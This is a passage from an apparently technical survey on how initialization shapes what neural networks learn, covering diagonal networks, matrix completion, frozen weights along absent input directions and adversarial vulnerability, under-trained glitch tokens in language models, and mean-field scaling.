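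The relative size of the initial weights in each layer also affects which solution training reaches. Azulay and colleagues replaced each squared weight with the product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight, and found that the penalty depends on the sum of their initial squares, not on their product. For example, two weights of 0.01 have the same product as weights of 1 and 0.0001. Training ends at $(0.995, 0.010)$ if every coordinate starts from the first pair, but at about $(0.811, 0.379)$, close to the minimum-norm solution, if every coordinate starts from the second. As in fully connected networks, an imbalance between layers can make training lazy even if the output starts near zero. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of them nonzero, strongly unbalanced networks had high test errors even at very small initialization scales.

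If the network has no second, subtracted copy of each unit, the signs of the initial weights affect the solution. Let $\beta_i = a_ib_i$, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ initially equal in size. Woodworth and colleagues showed that their sizes stay equal and that neither weight ever changes sign, so the sign of $\beta_i$ is fixed. For the input $(2,1)$, suppose that $\beta_1$ starts slightly negative and $\beta_2$ slightly positive. Training increases $\beta_1$, but $\beta_1$ cannot cross zero, so training ends near $(0, 2)$. The prediction on $(1,-2)$ is then about $-4$ instead of 1, even if the initial weights are made smaller.

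### More layers and slower starts

With $D$ layers, the coefficients become $u_i^D - v_i^D$. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if all the weights start at the same value, the two limits are the same as before. But with three or more layers, the initial scale no longer has to be exponentially small for the solution to come close to the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. This could help explain why deeper networks often reach sparse or low-rank solutions more easily in experiments.

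The shape of the initialization can matter even at infinitesimal scale in these deeper networks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that training then minimizes a weighted $\ell_1$ norm,

$$\sum_i \left(t_i^+\beta_i^+ + t_i^-\beta_i^-\right),$$

where $\beta_i^+$ and $\beta_i^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of $\beta_i$. The constants $t_i^+$ and $t_i^-$ depend on the relative sizes and signs of the initial weights. They measure how far a coefficient has to travel to escape from near zero, while the data determine its speed. The coefficient with the shortest travel time grows first.

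Suppose that a three-layer network trains on the input $(2,1)$ and that all the weights on a given coordinate start at nearly the same positive value $c_i$. The distance $t_i^+$ is then approximately $1/c_i$. With equal $c_i$, the first coefficient escapes first because it moves twice as fast, and training ends at $(1,0)$. If the initial weights on the second coordinate are three times as large, the second coefficient has a third as far to go, so it escapes first despite its lower speed, and training ends at $(0,2)$. In a two-layer network, the same threefold difference has no effect in the limit, because the escape time depends on the logarithm of the initial scale.

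Zhao and colleagues give a similar example with two training examples and four coefficients. The solution with the smallest ordinary $\ell_1$ norm uses the third and fourth features, with coefficients 1.43 and $-0.20$. Halving the penalty on the first feature gives a solution that uses the first and fourth instead, with coefficients 1.0 and $-0.71$. Both solutions are sparse, but they make different predictions on new inputs.

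They also describe all of training from an infinitesimal initialization. Most of the training time passes before the next coefficient escapes from its initial scale. After each escape, all the active coefficients quickly readjust to fit the data as well as they can without changing sign. To change sign, a coefficient would have to shrink back to its initial scale and escape again, which takes much longer than the readjustment. To show this clearly in a network with four features, Zhao and colleagues used an initial scale of $10^{-60}$ and high-precision arithmetic, so the limit is far from ordinary practice.

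Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated how two-layer networks with many random inputs train at finite initialization scales $\alpha$. With unlimited data and no weight decay, a coefficient whose true value is $\beta^*$ starts to grow visibly at about time $2\log(1/\alpha)/|\beta^*|$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, a coefficient of 1 appears around time 9 and a coefficient of 0.5 around time 18.

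When there are fewer examples than coefficients, a smaller initialization gives a lower final test error on sparse problems but slows training. The initial escape takes longer, and the loss also falls at a lower exponential rate near the end. In a test on gene expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the final errors agreed closely with the theory. The measured convergence rates did not match the predictions, although smaller initializations again trained more slowly.

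Weight decay eventually removes the trade-off. Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that with any positive decay, the network ends at the solution of $\ell_1$-regularized regression, whatever $\alpha$ is. A large initialization only delays this, because the network makes the same late switch away from the kernel solution that Lyu and colleagues found.

### Filling in a matrix

In matrix completion, the training data are some entries of a matrix and the model has to predict the others. If every entry is a separate parameter, this is linear regression in which each input selects one entry. The unobserved entries span the null space, so training leaves them at their initial values.

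Now write the matrix as a product of two trained factors, $W = W_2W_1$, with an inner dimension large enough to represent any matrix. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, which is zero at every unobserved entry. Under gradient flow on the factors,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\left(W_2W_2^T\,G + G\,W_1^TW_1\right).$$

The matrix $W_2W_2^T$ mixes the rows of $G$, and $W_1^TW_1$ mixes its columns, so an unobserved entry can change even though the loss does not depend on it. If the factors are large and random with a large inner dimension, both matrices are close to multiples of the identity, so they cause little mixing and the unobserved entries stay near their initial values.

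When the factors start small, training tends to produce a matrix of low rank. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches a set of orthogonal directions. If the factors also start balanced, with $W_2^TW_2 = W_1W_1^T$, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its own size. As with the coefficients of a diagonal network, the ones that grow early then grow faster than the rest. For example, if three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known to be 1, the matrix can have rank one only if the fourth is also 1. Training each entry separately would instead leave the fourth at its initial value.

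Woodworth and colleagues tested this on larger low-rank matrices. Training from small factors recovered the missing entries from relatively few observations, while lazy training needed a number of observations comparable to the size of the whole matrix. A wide factorization can be lazy even when its initial product $W_2W_1$ is close to zero. With independent random weights and inner dimension $k$, positive and negative terms partly cancel in $W_2W_1$ but not on the diagonals of $W_2W_2^T$ and $W_1^TW_1$, so the diagonal entries are larger than the entries of the product by a factor of about $\sqrt k$.

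The natural counterpart of the $\ell_1$ norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and others conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from a small initialization finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the data. The conjecture holds in several special cases, including when the observation matrices are diagonal, which reduces the problem to a diagonal network.

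### An entry that grows without bound

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample with only one missing entry. The solutions are the matrices

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where both singular values are 1. But all these matrices have determinant $-1$, and training may be unable to reach any of them.

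The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values. For the determinant to change sign, a singular value would have to pass through zero. It cannot do so in finite time, because its rate of change shrinks in proportion to its size. If the determinant is positive at the start, it therefore stays positive, and throughout training

$$W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21}.$$

As the loss approaches zero, the right side approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0. The inequality then requires $|W_{11}|$ to grow at least in proportion to $1/|W_{22}|$. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, a loss of 0.0001 means that $|W_{22}|$ is at most 0.0141 and $|W_{11}|$ is at least 68. At a loss of 0.000001, $|W_{11}|$ is at least 700.

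As the model fits the three observed entries more closely, its prediction $x$ for the fourth diverges, and so does every norm of the matrix. The singular values approach $|x|$ and $1/|x|$, so the matrix gets closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen therefore proposed that training favors low rank rather than a small norm.

The paper proves that the loss converges to zero for two factors whose product starts at $\alpha I$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Experiments with random starts and with deeper factorizations showed the same growth, and it was much stronger with three or more factors than with two.

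The argument also works if the lower right entry is a small positive number $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. A positive initial determinant then forces $x$ to be at least $1/\varepsilon$ in the limit of zero loss, while for $\varepsilon \le 1$ the nuclear norm is smallest at $x = \varepsilon$.

| Observed entry $\varepsilon$ | Missing entry with the smallest nuclear norm | Missing entry after training from a positive determinant |
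|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | at least 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | at least 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | at least 10 |
| 0 | 0 | unbounded |

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the same matrix minimizes both nuclear norm and rank, which helps explain why experiments on ordinary low-rank matrices can seem to support the conjecture. The counterexample relies on data that no rank-one matrix fits exactly but that rank-one matrices with a very large entry fit almost exactly. It rules out norm minimization as a general law for matrix factorization, but it does not show that norm minimization predicts badly on typical problems.

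The sign of the initial determinant matters at any scale, like the signs in a diagonal network, because multiplying a $2\times2$ starting matrix by a small positive number does not change the sign of its determinant. Under common random initializations, the determinant is positive with probability one half. If it is negative, the argument does not rule out the missing entry settling at a finite value. Two runs with equally small random weights can therefore predict very different values for the missing entry.

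Training tends toward low rank here, but researchers have proved this only in particular settings. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies factorizations that start at a multiple of the identity and approximate a fully observed matrix. It proves that this tendency survives small perturbations of that matrix. Because every entry is observed, however, the low rank describes a stage of training rather than a choice among interpolating solutions.

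### Small starts in nonlinear networks

Experiments suggest that small initial weights also lead nonlinear networks to simple solutions, but no known penalty plays the role of $Q_\alpha$ for them in general. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes theoretical results for homogeneous networks. Near the origin, the weights turn toward particular directions before they grow much. The direction they approach depends on their initial direction, so the shape of the initialization can matter no matter how small its scale is. Many neurons stay close to zero during this stage, and the network then approaches a saddle point, where the loss stops falling for a while.

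Kumar and Haupt proved that near such saddle points, the remaining small weights stay small but again turn toward particular directions. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle point with more active neurons, much as a diagonal network adds one coefficient at a time. Nobody has proved that this pattern continues throughout the training of deep networks.

Starting from small weights also does not guarantee small final weights. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) reports experiments in which networks were trained with weight decay on examples labeled by a single "teacher" neuron. Small starts led to a solution in which all the active neurons pointed in one direction, with a squared weight norm close to 2, the same as the teacher's. Larger starts led to solutions with a noticeably smaller norm. These were global minima of the loss including weight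 decay, while the solution from a small start was only a local minimum.

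## Nonlinear networks: input directions and tokens absent from training

One part of the linear result holds exactly in nonlinear networks, however much their features change. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so that it computes $z = Wx + b$, with one row of $W$ for each neuron. Everything after it can be arbitrary, including the number of layers, the activation functions and the loss. The loss depends on $W$ only through the products $Wx_i$, so the chain rule gives

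$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, x_i^T.$$

The error signal $\delta_i$ is a vector that contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each neuron's input on example $i$. It depends on all the weights and changes throughout training. But if a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every training input, then

$$(\nabla_W L)\,v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,(x_i\cdot v) = 0,$$

whatever the error signals are. $Wv$ therefore keeps its initial value.

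This result holds at any width, and it extends to minibatches and momentum for the same reason as in the linear model. It fails under weight decay, and also under Adam, except on coordinates that are zero in every example. The direction can also combine several coordinates. If two pixels have the same value in every training image, the difference between their weights stays at its initial value even though both weights change.

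Many pixels near the border are black in every MNIST image, and without explicit regularization the first-layer weights on these pixels stay at their initial values (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*). Convolutional networks have fewer such weights because they apply the same small filter to every part of the image, so an input direction is absent only if it is missing from every patch. A 5-by-5 filter on a gray image has 25 input directions, and the patches usually cover most of them.

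### What the rest of the network does with frozen weights

As in two-layer linear networks, the function can still change along an absent direction $v$ even though the first-layer weights along $v$ keep their initial values. Adding $v$ to an input $x$ changes what the first layer computes from $Wx + b$ to $Wx + b + W_0v$, where $W_0$ holds the initial weights. Training leaves $W_0v$ unchanged but changes how the later layers process it.

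If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, then $W_0v$ is a vector of independent random numbers with variance $\lVert v\rVert^2/d$. Training never used these numbers, so they are independent of everything the network has learned. Moving an input off the data by $v$ therefore has the same effect as adding random noise to the first hidden layer, drawn once for each $v$.

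In deeper layers, the gradient has the same form, with the previous layer's activations in place of the inputs. Each update lies in the span of the current activations, but this span shifts as training changes the layers below. If a layer takes input from 1,000 neurons and there are 100 training examples, each update leaves the weights unchanged along at least 900 directions. Those directions change between updates, so over many steps training can change the weights along all 1,000.

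A neuron that outputs zero on every training input throughout training is an exception, because its outgoing weights get no gradient. If it is a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation stays negative on those inputs, its incoming weights get no gradient either, so all its weights keep their initial values. An input unlike the training data can still activate it.

Late in training the activations stabilize, and deeper layers come closer to having a fixed null space. Poggio and colleagues argued that near a point of zero squared loss, the loss of an overparameterized deep network is approximately quadratic, with some completely flat directions, so gradient descent behaves there as it does in a linear model. But which directions are flat depends on the weights that training has reached, and these may be far from their initial values.

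### One direction that flips every label

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Frozen weights can produce them even in a network with two hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = \sigma(w_1\cdot x) - \sigma(w_2\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. Let the training inputs be $(1,0)$ with target 1 and $(-1,0)$ with target $-1$, and let the starting weights be $w_1 = (0.3, -0.5)$ and $w_2 = (-0.3, 0.5)$. If only these weights train, they end at $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$, which fits both examples. On the inputs $(1,s)$ and $(-1,s)$, the outputs are now $1 - 0.5s$ and $-1 - 0.5s$.

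Raising the second coordinate lowers the output at both points, although this coordinate never varied in training. The first input changes class beyond $s = 2$ and the second below $s = -2$. If the second coordinates of the weights had started ten times smaller, these thresholds would be $s = \pm20$.

Melamed and colleagues proved that this happens in larger networks. They study

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

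with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ input coordinates. The training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension $d - \ell$, so $\ell$ directions are absent. The first-layer weights start as Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and gradient descent or SGD trains them on the logistic loss. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm1/\sqrt m$ with random signs and do not train.

At an input $x_0$ in the data subspace, let $k$ be the number of active neurons, those with a nonnegative input. The part of the gradient of $N$ that is orthogonal to the data is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the active neurons, where $\hat w_i$ is the frozen part of $w_i$. Each $\hat w_i$ has $\ell$ independent coordinates of variance $1/d$, and which neurons are active does not depend on them. The sum therefore has an expected squared norm of $k\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, its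 norm is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

Only the fraction of active neurons enters the bound, so making the network wider does not help.

Suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates but lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, and half the neurons are active. The bound is then 0.49, and the gradient's component in the absent directions has a typical norm of 0.69. The untrained network's full gradient has a typical norm of 0.71, so nearly all of it is in the absent directions, where training does not reduce it.

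A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a label will flip, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a particular perturbation. To lower a positive output, it moves the input along

$$\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i - \sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i,$$

and to raise a negative output, it moves the input the opposite way. Each neuron's own frozen weights appear in the sum, which raises the input of neurons with negative output weights and lowers that of the others. Neurons that switch on or off as a result only help to lower the output. The gradient itself would not have worked in the proof, because it contains only the neurons that are active at $x_0$ and could turn on others with the wrong sign.

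The same direction works for every input in the data subspace, and only the length of the step varies. With high probability, a label flips within a distance of

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ counts the active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to $N(x_0)$.

Each neuron also receives random contributions from the frozen weights of all the others. The proof keeps these contributions small by requiring $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With 784 input coordinates, this condition allows at most three hidden neurons, and a network with 100 neurons would need about 64,000 absent directions. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation, and a rough calculation supports this view. To first order, a step of length $s$ along their direction changes the output by about $s\,(k/m)\sqrt{\ell/d}$, an estimate that requires $\ell$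 to be large, but not large relative to $m$.

If the output is 5, half the neurons are active and most directions are absent, the estimated perturbation has a length of about 10. This is a substantial change to an input with 784 coordinates of size one, which has a length of 28. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, scaled in the same way, has a length of 388, and the estimate is still about 10. Melamed and colleagues argue that the output grows only slowly with the dimension, since the logistic loss gives almost no gradient once an example is well classified. The theorem's bound is much weaker at small sizes because of its constants. If a quarter of the neurons count toward $k'$, the bound is about 230 for both inputs.

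### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation $\beta$, the orthogonal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with high probability. Melamed and colleagues therefore suggest reducing $\beta$ from the usual $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$, which bounds the gradient by $1/\sqrt d$. The perturbation then has to be about as long as the input. For inputs with 784 coordinates, the starting weights would be 40 times smaller than usual.

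Weight decay eventually has the same effect. With 784 coordinates, it reaches the same gradient bound in about $3.7/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 37,000 steps if $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$.

Their experiments go beyond the theorem by training all the layers. In one, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned to classify seven points on a line in the plane. With PyTorch's default initialization, the boundary between the classes passed close to the points on either side of the line. When they divided the initial weights by three or added an L2 penalty, the boundary moved much farther away in the direction orthogonal to the line. A five-layer network behaved the same way. Training stopped once every point had an output of at least 0.3 on the correct side, so these networks classified the points with fairly low confidence, which made their labels easier to flip.

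For a larger test, they projected MNIST onto its 32 directions of greatest variance and trained a three-layer network, dividing only the first layer's initial weights by various factors. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each of 200 points. Smaller initial weights made the network more robust to unrestricted perturbations and to those orthogonal to the data, but had almost no effect on its robustness to perturbations within the data subspace. This is the expected result if the frozen weights caused the difference.

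The projection leaves exactly zero variance along the absent directions, whereas the original images vary slightly along most of them. In MNIST, 86 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 for 95%, with the rest spread thinly over many others. Gradient descent trains the weights along these remaining directions, but slowly.

Experiments by Izmailov and colleagues on unprojected MNIST suggest that input directions nearly absent from the training data behave much like absent ones. They compared ordinary training that included a weight penalty with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many weight settings drawn from the posterior. As in the linear model, weights that do not affect the training predictions stay random in every draw. Along the lowest-variance directions, the first-layer weights were close to zero after ordinary training, but in the Bayesian networks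 they were spread out almost exactly as in the prior. Adding noise along the 50 lowest-variance directions hardly affected the ordinary network but greatly reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy.

Averaging over draws would cancel these random weights in a linear model, but not in a network with ReLU neurons, where noise that turns some neurons on and others off changes the average output. Izmailov and colleagues set out to explain an earlier experiment in which a Bayesian network classified heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images with 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for ordinary training, although the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

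The Bayesian networks improved when their first-layer weights had a prior with the same covariance as the inputs, plus a small constant variance in every direction. Under this prior, the weights vary little along directions absent from the data. Drawing an ordinary network's starting weights from the same distribution should shrink the part of the weights that training leaves unchanged, without making the rest small.

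### Curved data and shifted clusters

Real images do not lie in a flat subspace, and a curved set usually spans the whole space. For example, points on a circle span the plane, so training changes every first-layer weight, even though at each point the data do not extend perpendicular to the circle. Melamed and colleagues ask, as an open problem, for which curved sets and networks a small perturbation orthogonal to the data at $x_0$ will flip the label.

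Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study data in several clusters. The clusters extend along the same few directions, but a random shift gives each its own position in the full space. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on the logistic loss classifies new points from the clusters correctly. But a perturbation orthogonal to the clusters can flip the labels, and the largest change it makes to any single coordinate approaches zero as the number of extra dimensions grows.

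The shifts differ between clusters, so they help identify the class, and the network learns to use them. The perturbation moves an input along a combination of these shifts, which lies in the data span apart from noise. The vulnerability therefore comes from learned weights and does not depend on initialization, unlike the one in Melamed's theorem.

Haldar and colleagues also argue that Melamed's result depends on stopping early, because the frozen weights become negligible relative to the others as training on the logistic loss continues. This is correct in the limit, but training approaches the limit very slowly, as it does in linear models. When both layers train, the other weights grow only as $\sqrt{\log t}$, so extending a run from $10^4$ to $10^8$ units of time makes them about 1.4 times as large.

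In their simulations with 1,000 points from shifted clusters, small starting weights and weight decay each made the network slightly more robust, but it remained vulnerable to orthogonal perturbations. They also added gray borders to MNIST images, which adds input dimensions but no information, and smaller perturbations were then enough to make the trained networks misclassify images. These networks were convolutional, so frozen first-layer weights are probably not the cause, though a later fully connected layer might have nearly frozen weights on the constant border. Networks trained to distinguish dogs from churches were also more vulnerable to perturbations at 320 by 320 pixels than at 64 by 64, while the estimated dimension of the data stayed at about 30.

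Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data, removes the problem of absent directions because the perturbations can point in any direction. But absent directions only partly explain adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that earlier experiments also found adversarial examples within the set of realistic images.

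### Tokens as input directions

Absent directions are easy to identify in the input layer of a language model. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one, called its input embedding. This lookup is a fully connected first layer whose input for token number $i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying that vector by the embedding matrix selects row $i$. If a token never appears in training, its coordinate is always zero and its row gets no gradient. Adam doesn't update the row either, because the absent direction is a single coordinate.

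A vocabulary can contain unused tokens because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset, and a string that is common in that dataset can be rare or missing in the model's training data. Developers typically build the tokenizer by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging neighboring pairs, which also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, "TheNitrome" is an intermediate step in building the token for the username "TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the fragment hardly ever occurs on its own.

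Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such under-trained tokens from a model's weights. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a famous glitch token, meaning one that causes strange outputs. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo look for input embeddings with an unusually small norm. If the model uses the same embeddings for both, they look for embeddings that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, using three prompts that would lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. They count a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

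They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public. The norm of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token occurred, across ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
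| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,047 | 1.35% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |

Models that share a tokenizer give the clearest evidence that training data cause the problem. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. These include "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and has only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo v1.7 uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with other data and has more than 170.

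Land and Bartolo also tested commercial models by asking them to reformat a list of passwords without changing any of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced many of the under-trained tokens with something else and then could not distinguish the replacement from the original, or they produced repetitive output. One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared to make the model end its answer.

### Weight decay, shared embeddings and the softmax

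Whether an unseen token really keeps its initial embedding depends on how the developers set up training, and Land and Bartolo found several variants.

| Setup | Input embedding of an unseen token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate embeddings, no weight decay | Keeps its initial value | OLMo v1 |
| Separate embeddings, decay on all weights | Shrinks toward zero | OLMo v1.7 |
| Separate embeddings, decay only on weights in use | Keeps its initial value | GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
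| Shared input and output embeddings | Moves away from the hidden states | GPT-2, Gemma, Command R |

In the second case, decay makes unseen tokens easy to detect but not necessarily harmless. Decay shortens an embedding without changing its direction, and many transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard length before passing it to the first layer. That layer therefore receives the same random vector as it would without decay, until the embedding becomes so small that the constant added to avoid division by zero dominates the rescaling.

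In the last case, the embedding moves because of the softmax. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final hidden state $h$ with every token's output embedding and converts the results into probabilities that sum to one. Raising the probability of the correct token means lowering all the others. If token $r$ is never the correct answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output embedding is

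$$\nabla_{w_r}L = \sum_j p_{r|j}\,h_j,$$

where $p_{r|j}$ is the probability the model gives to the token at position $j$. Every training step therefore pushes the embedding away from the hidden states, even though the token never appears.

The push weakens as the probability falls. If the hidden state were always the same vector $h$, and the other tokens' scores stayed constant, the probability under gradient flow would be

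$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1/p(0) + \lVert h\rVert^2 t}.$$

Training pushes the output embeddings of all unseen tokens in nearly the same way, so they come to point in a similar direction, which is why Land and Bartolo can recognize these tokens. When input and output embeddings are shared, this push also moves the input embedding, so the token no longer has an exactly frozen component.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, studied tokens that are rare in training rather than absent. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and, in a second run, froze the embeddings of the rarest 20% of tokens at their initial values. With freezing, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on frequent tokens, from 16.58 to 16.48, and the embeddings as a whole spread out more evenly in all directions. Perplexity on the rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018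 because the model could no longer learn their embeddings.

They then weakened the push on rare tokens and left the rest of the gradient unchanged. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. So the model predicts rare tokens poorly both because they get few useful updates and because the many updates meant for other tokens also affect them.

### Newer models

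Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the input embeddings of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. About 936 tokens, roughly 0.5% of the 201,088 listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, had a norm near 2, while the largest norms exceeded 200. These are reserved tokens, bytes that rarely or never occur in valid text, and a single anomalous byte sequence. Finke infers that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay shrank their embeddings. One commenter objected that the inference assumes a particular form of weight decay and separate input and output embeddings, and that many other factors affect the norm.

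Most of the tokens that cause trouble in practice were not in this group. GPT-5 uses the same basic tokenizer, and when Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The answer was close in meaning to the original word, so the model had probably learned something about it. Some Abkhaz tokens, and many from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had unusually large norms in gpt-oss, whereas decay would shrink the norm of an unseen token. Finke did not find an explanation for the large norms. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to too few occurrences for a stable embedding to form. This explanation includes tokens that training has changed, but not enough.

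Glitch tokens are much more common under a broader definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8 27B's, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.43% for Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests. A model receives a token as a single unit and has to learn its spelling indirectly, so it can fail to count the letters of a token that it otherwise uses correctly. *GlitchPatch* also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

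Their repair leaves the model unchanged and replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. Deleting the rule that creates a glitch token can damage normal tokens. For example, Qwen's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", and without that step it splits the word into three pieces, which the model handles worse. They therefore search for the best replacement for each glitch token and apply it only where that token occurs in the input. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. If a glitch token's embedding is untrained, the replacement avoids the input direction absent from training, because the same text then enters the model through trained embeddings.

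## Very wide networks that learn features: does the random seed still matter?

A program's random seed fixes the random numbers it draws, including a network's starting weights. In the networks of Melamed and colleagues, the untrained part of those weights gave the output a random slope along absent directions, and widening the network didn't reduce it. The reason is the size of the output layer. Their output weights were $\pm1/\sqrt m$, as in NTK scaling. Mean-field scaling divides the sum over neurons by $m$ instead:

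$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Random contributions from different neurons then cancel as the network widens, while learned contributions, which have a common direction, add up.

### Two ways to scale the output layer

Under mean-field scaling, the gradient for each neuron's weights is of order $1/m$, so training needs a learning rate proportional to $m$. Each weight then moves by an amount that does not shrink with width.

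| | NTK scaling, $1/\sqrt m$ | Mean-field scaling, $1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Independent of width | Proportional to $m$ |
| Size of the initial function | Independent of width | About $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Change in each neuron's weights | About $1/\sqrt m$ | Independent of width |
| Infinite-width limit | Lazy | Learns features |

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study networks of any depth whose multipliers, initial weights and learning rate scale as powers of the width. They proved that if such a network neither diverges nor stays unchanged during training, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. In every feature-learning limit, the initial function is zero, and the trained function is the same for every seed, given the data and the order of the examples. The classification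 assumes tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows.

PyTorch's default scaling has no feature-learning limit. With a learning rate larger than order $1/m$ the outputs diverge, and at order $1/m$ the infinitely wide network is lazy, although finite networks with these settings still learn features. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal-update scaling, divides the output by a further $\sqrt m$ and enlarges the first layer's updates, so that every layer learns features. With one hidden layer it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. In a test on learning word vectors, the infinite-width limit of this scaling did better than both the lazy limit and finite networks, which approached it as they widened.

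### Why the seed drops out

With one hidden layer, the argument is short. Let $r_i$ be the residual on example $i$. Under gradient descent on the squared loss with learning rate $\eta m$, one step changes neuron $j$ by

$$\Delta a_j = -\eta\sum_i r_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i), \qquad \Delta w_j = -\eta\sum_i r_i\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

The other neurons enter these equations only through the residuals. Before training, the output is an average of $m$ independent terms with mean zero, so in a very wide network it is practically zero and every seed has the same residuals. Each neuron's first update is then a fixed function of its own starting weights. The neurons therefore stay independent of one another, the next output is again an average of independent terms, and the same reasoning covers each later step. In the limit, the trained function is an expectation over neurons,

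$$f(x) = \mathbb E\left[a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\right].$$

Yang and Hu proved this for SGD with a single input coordinate and a smooth activation function, and say that extending the proof to more coordinates is straightforward.

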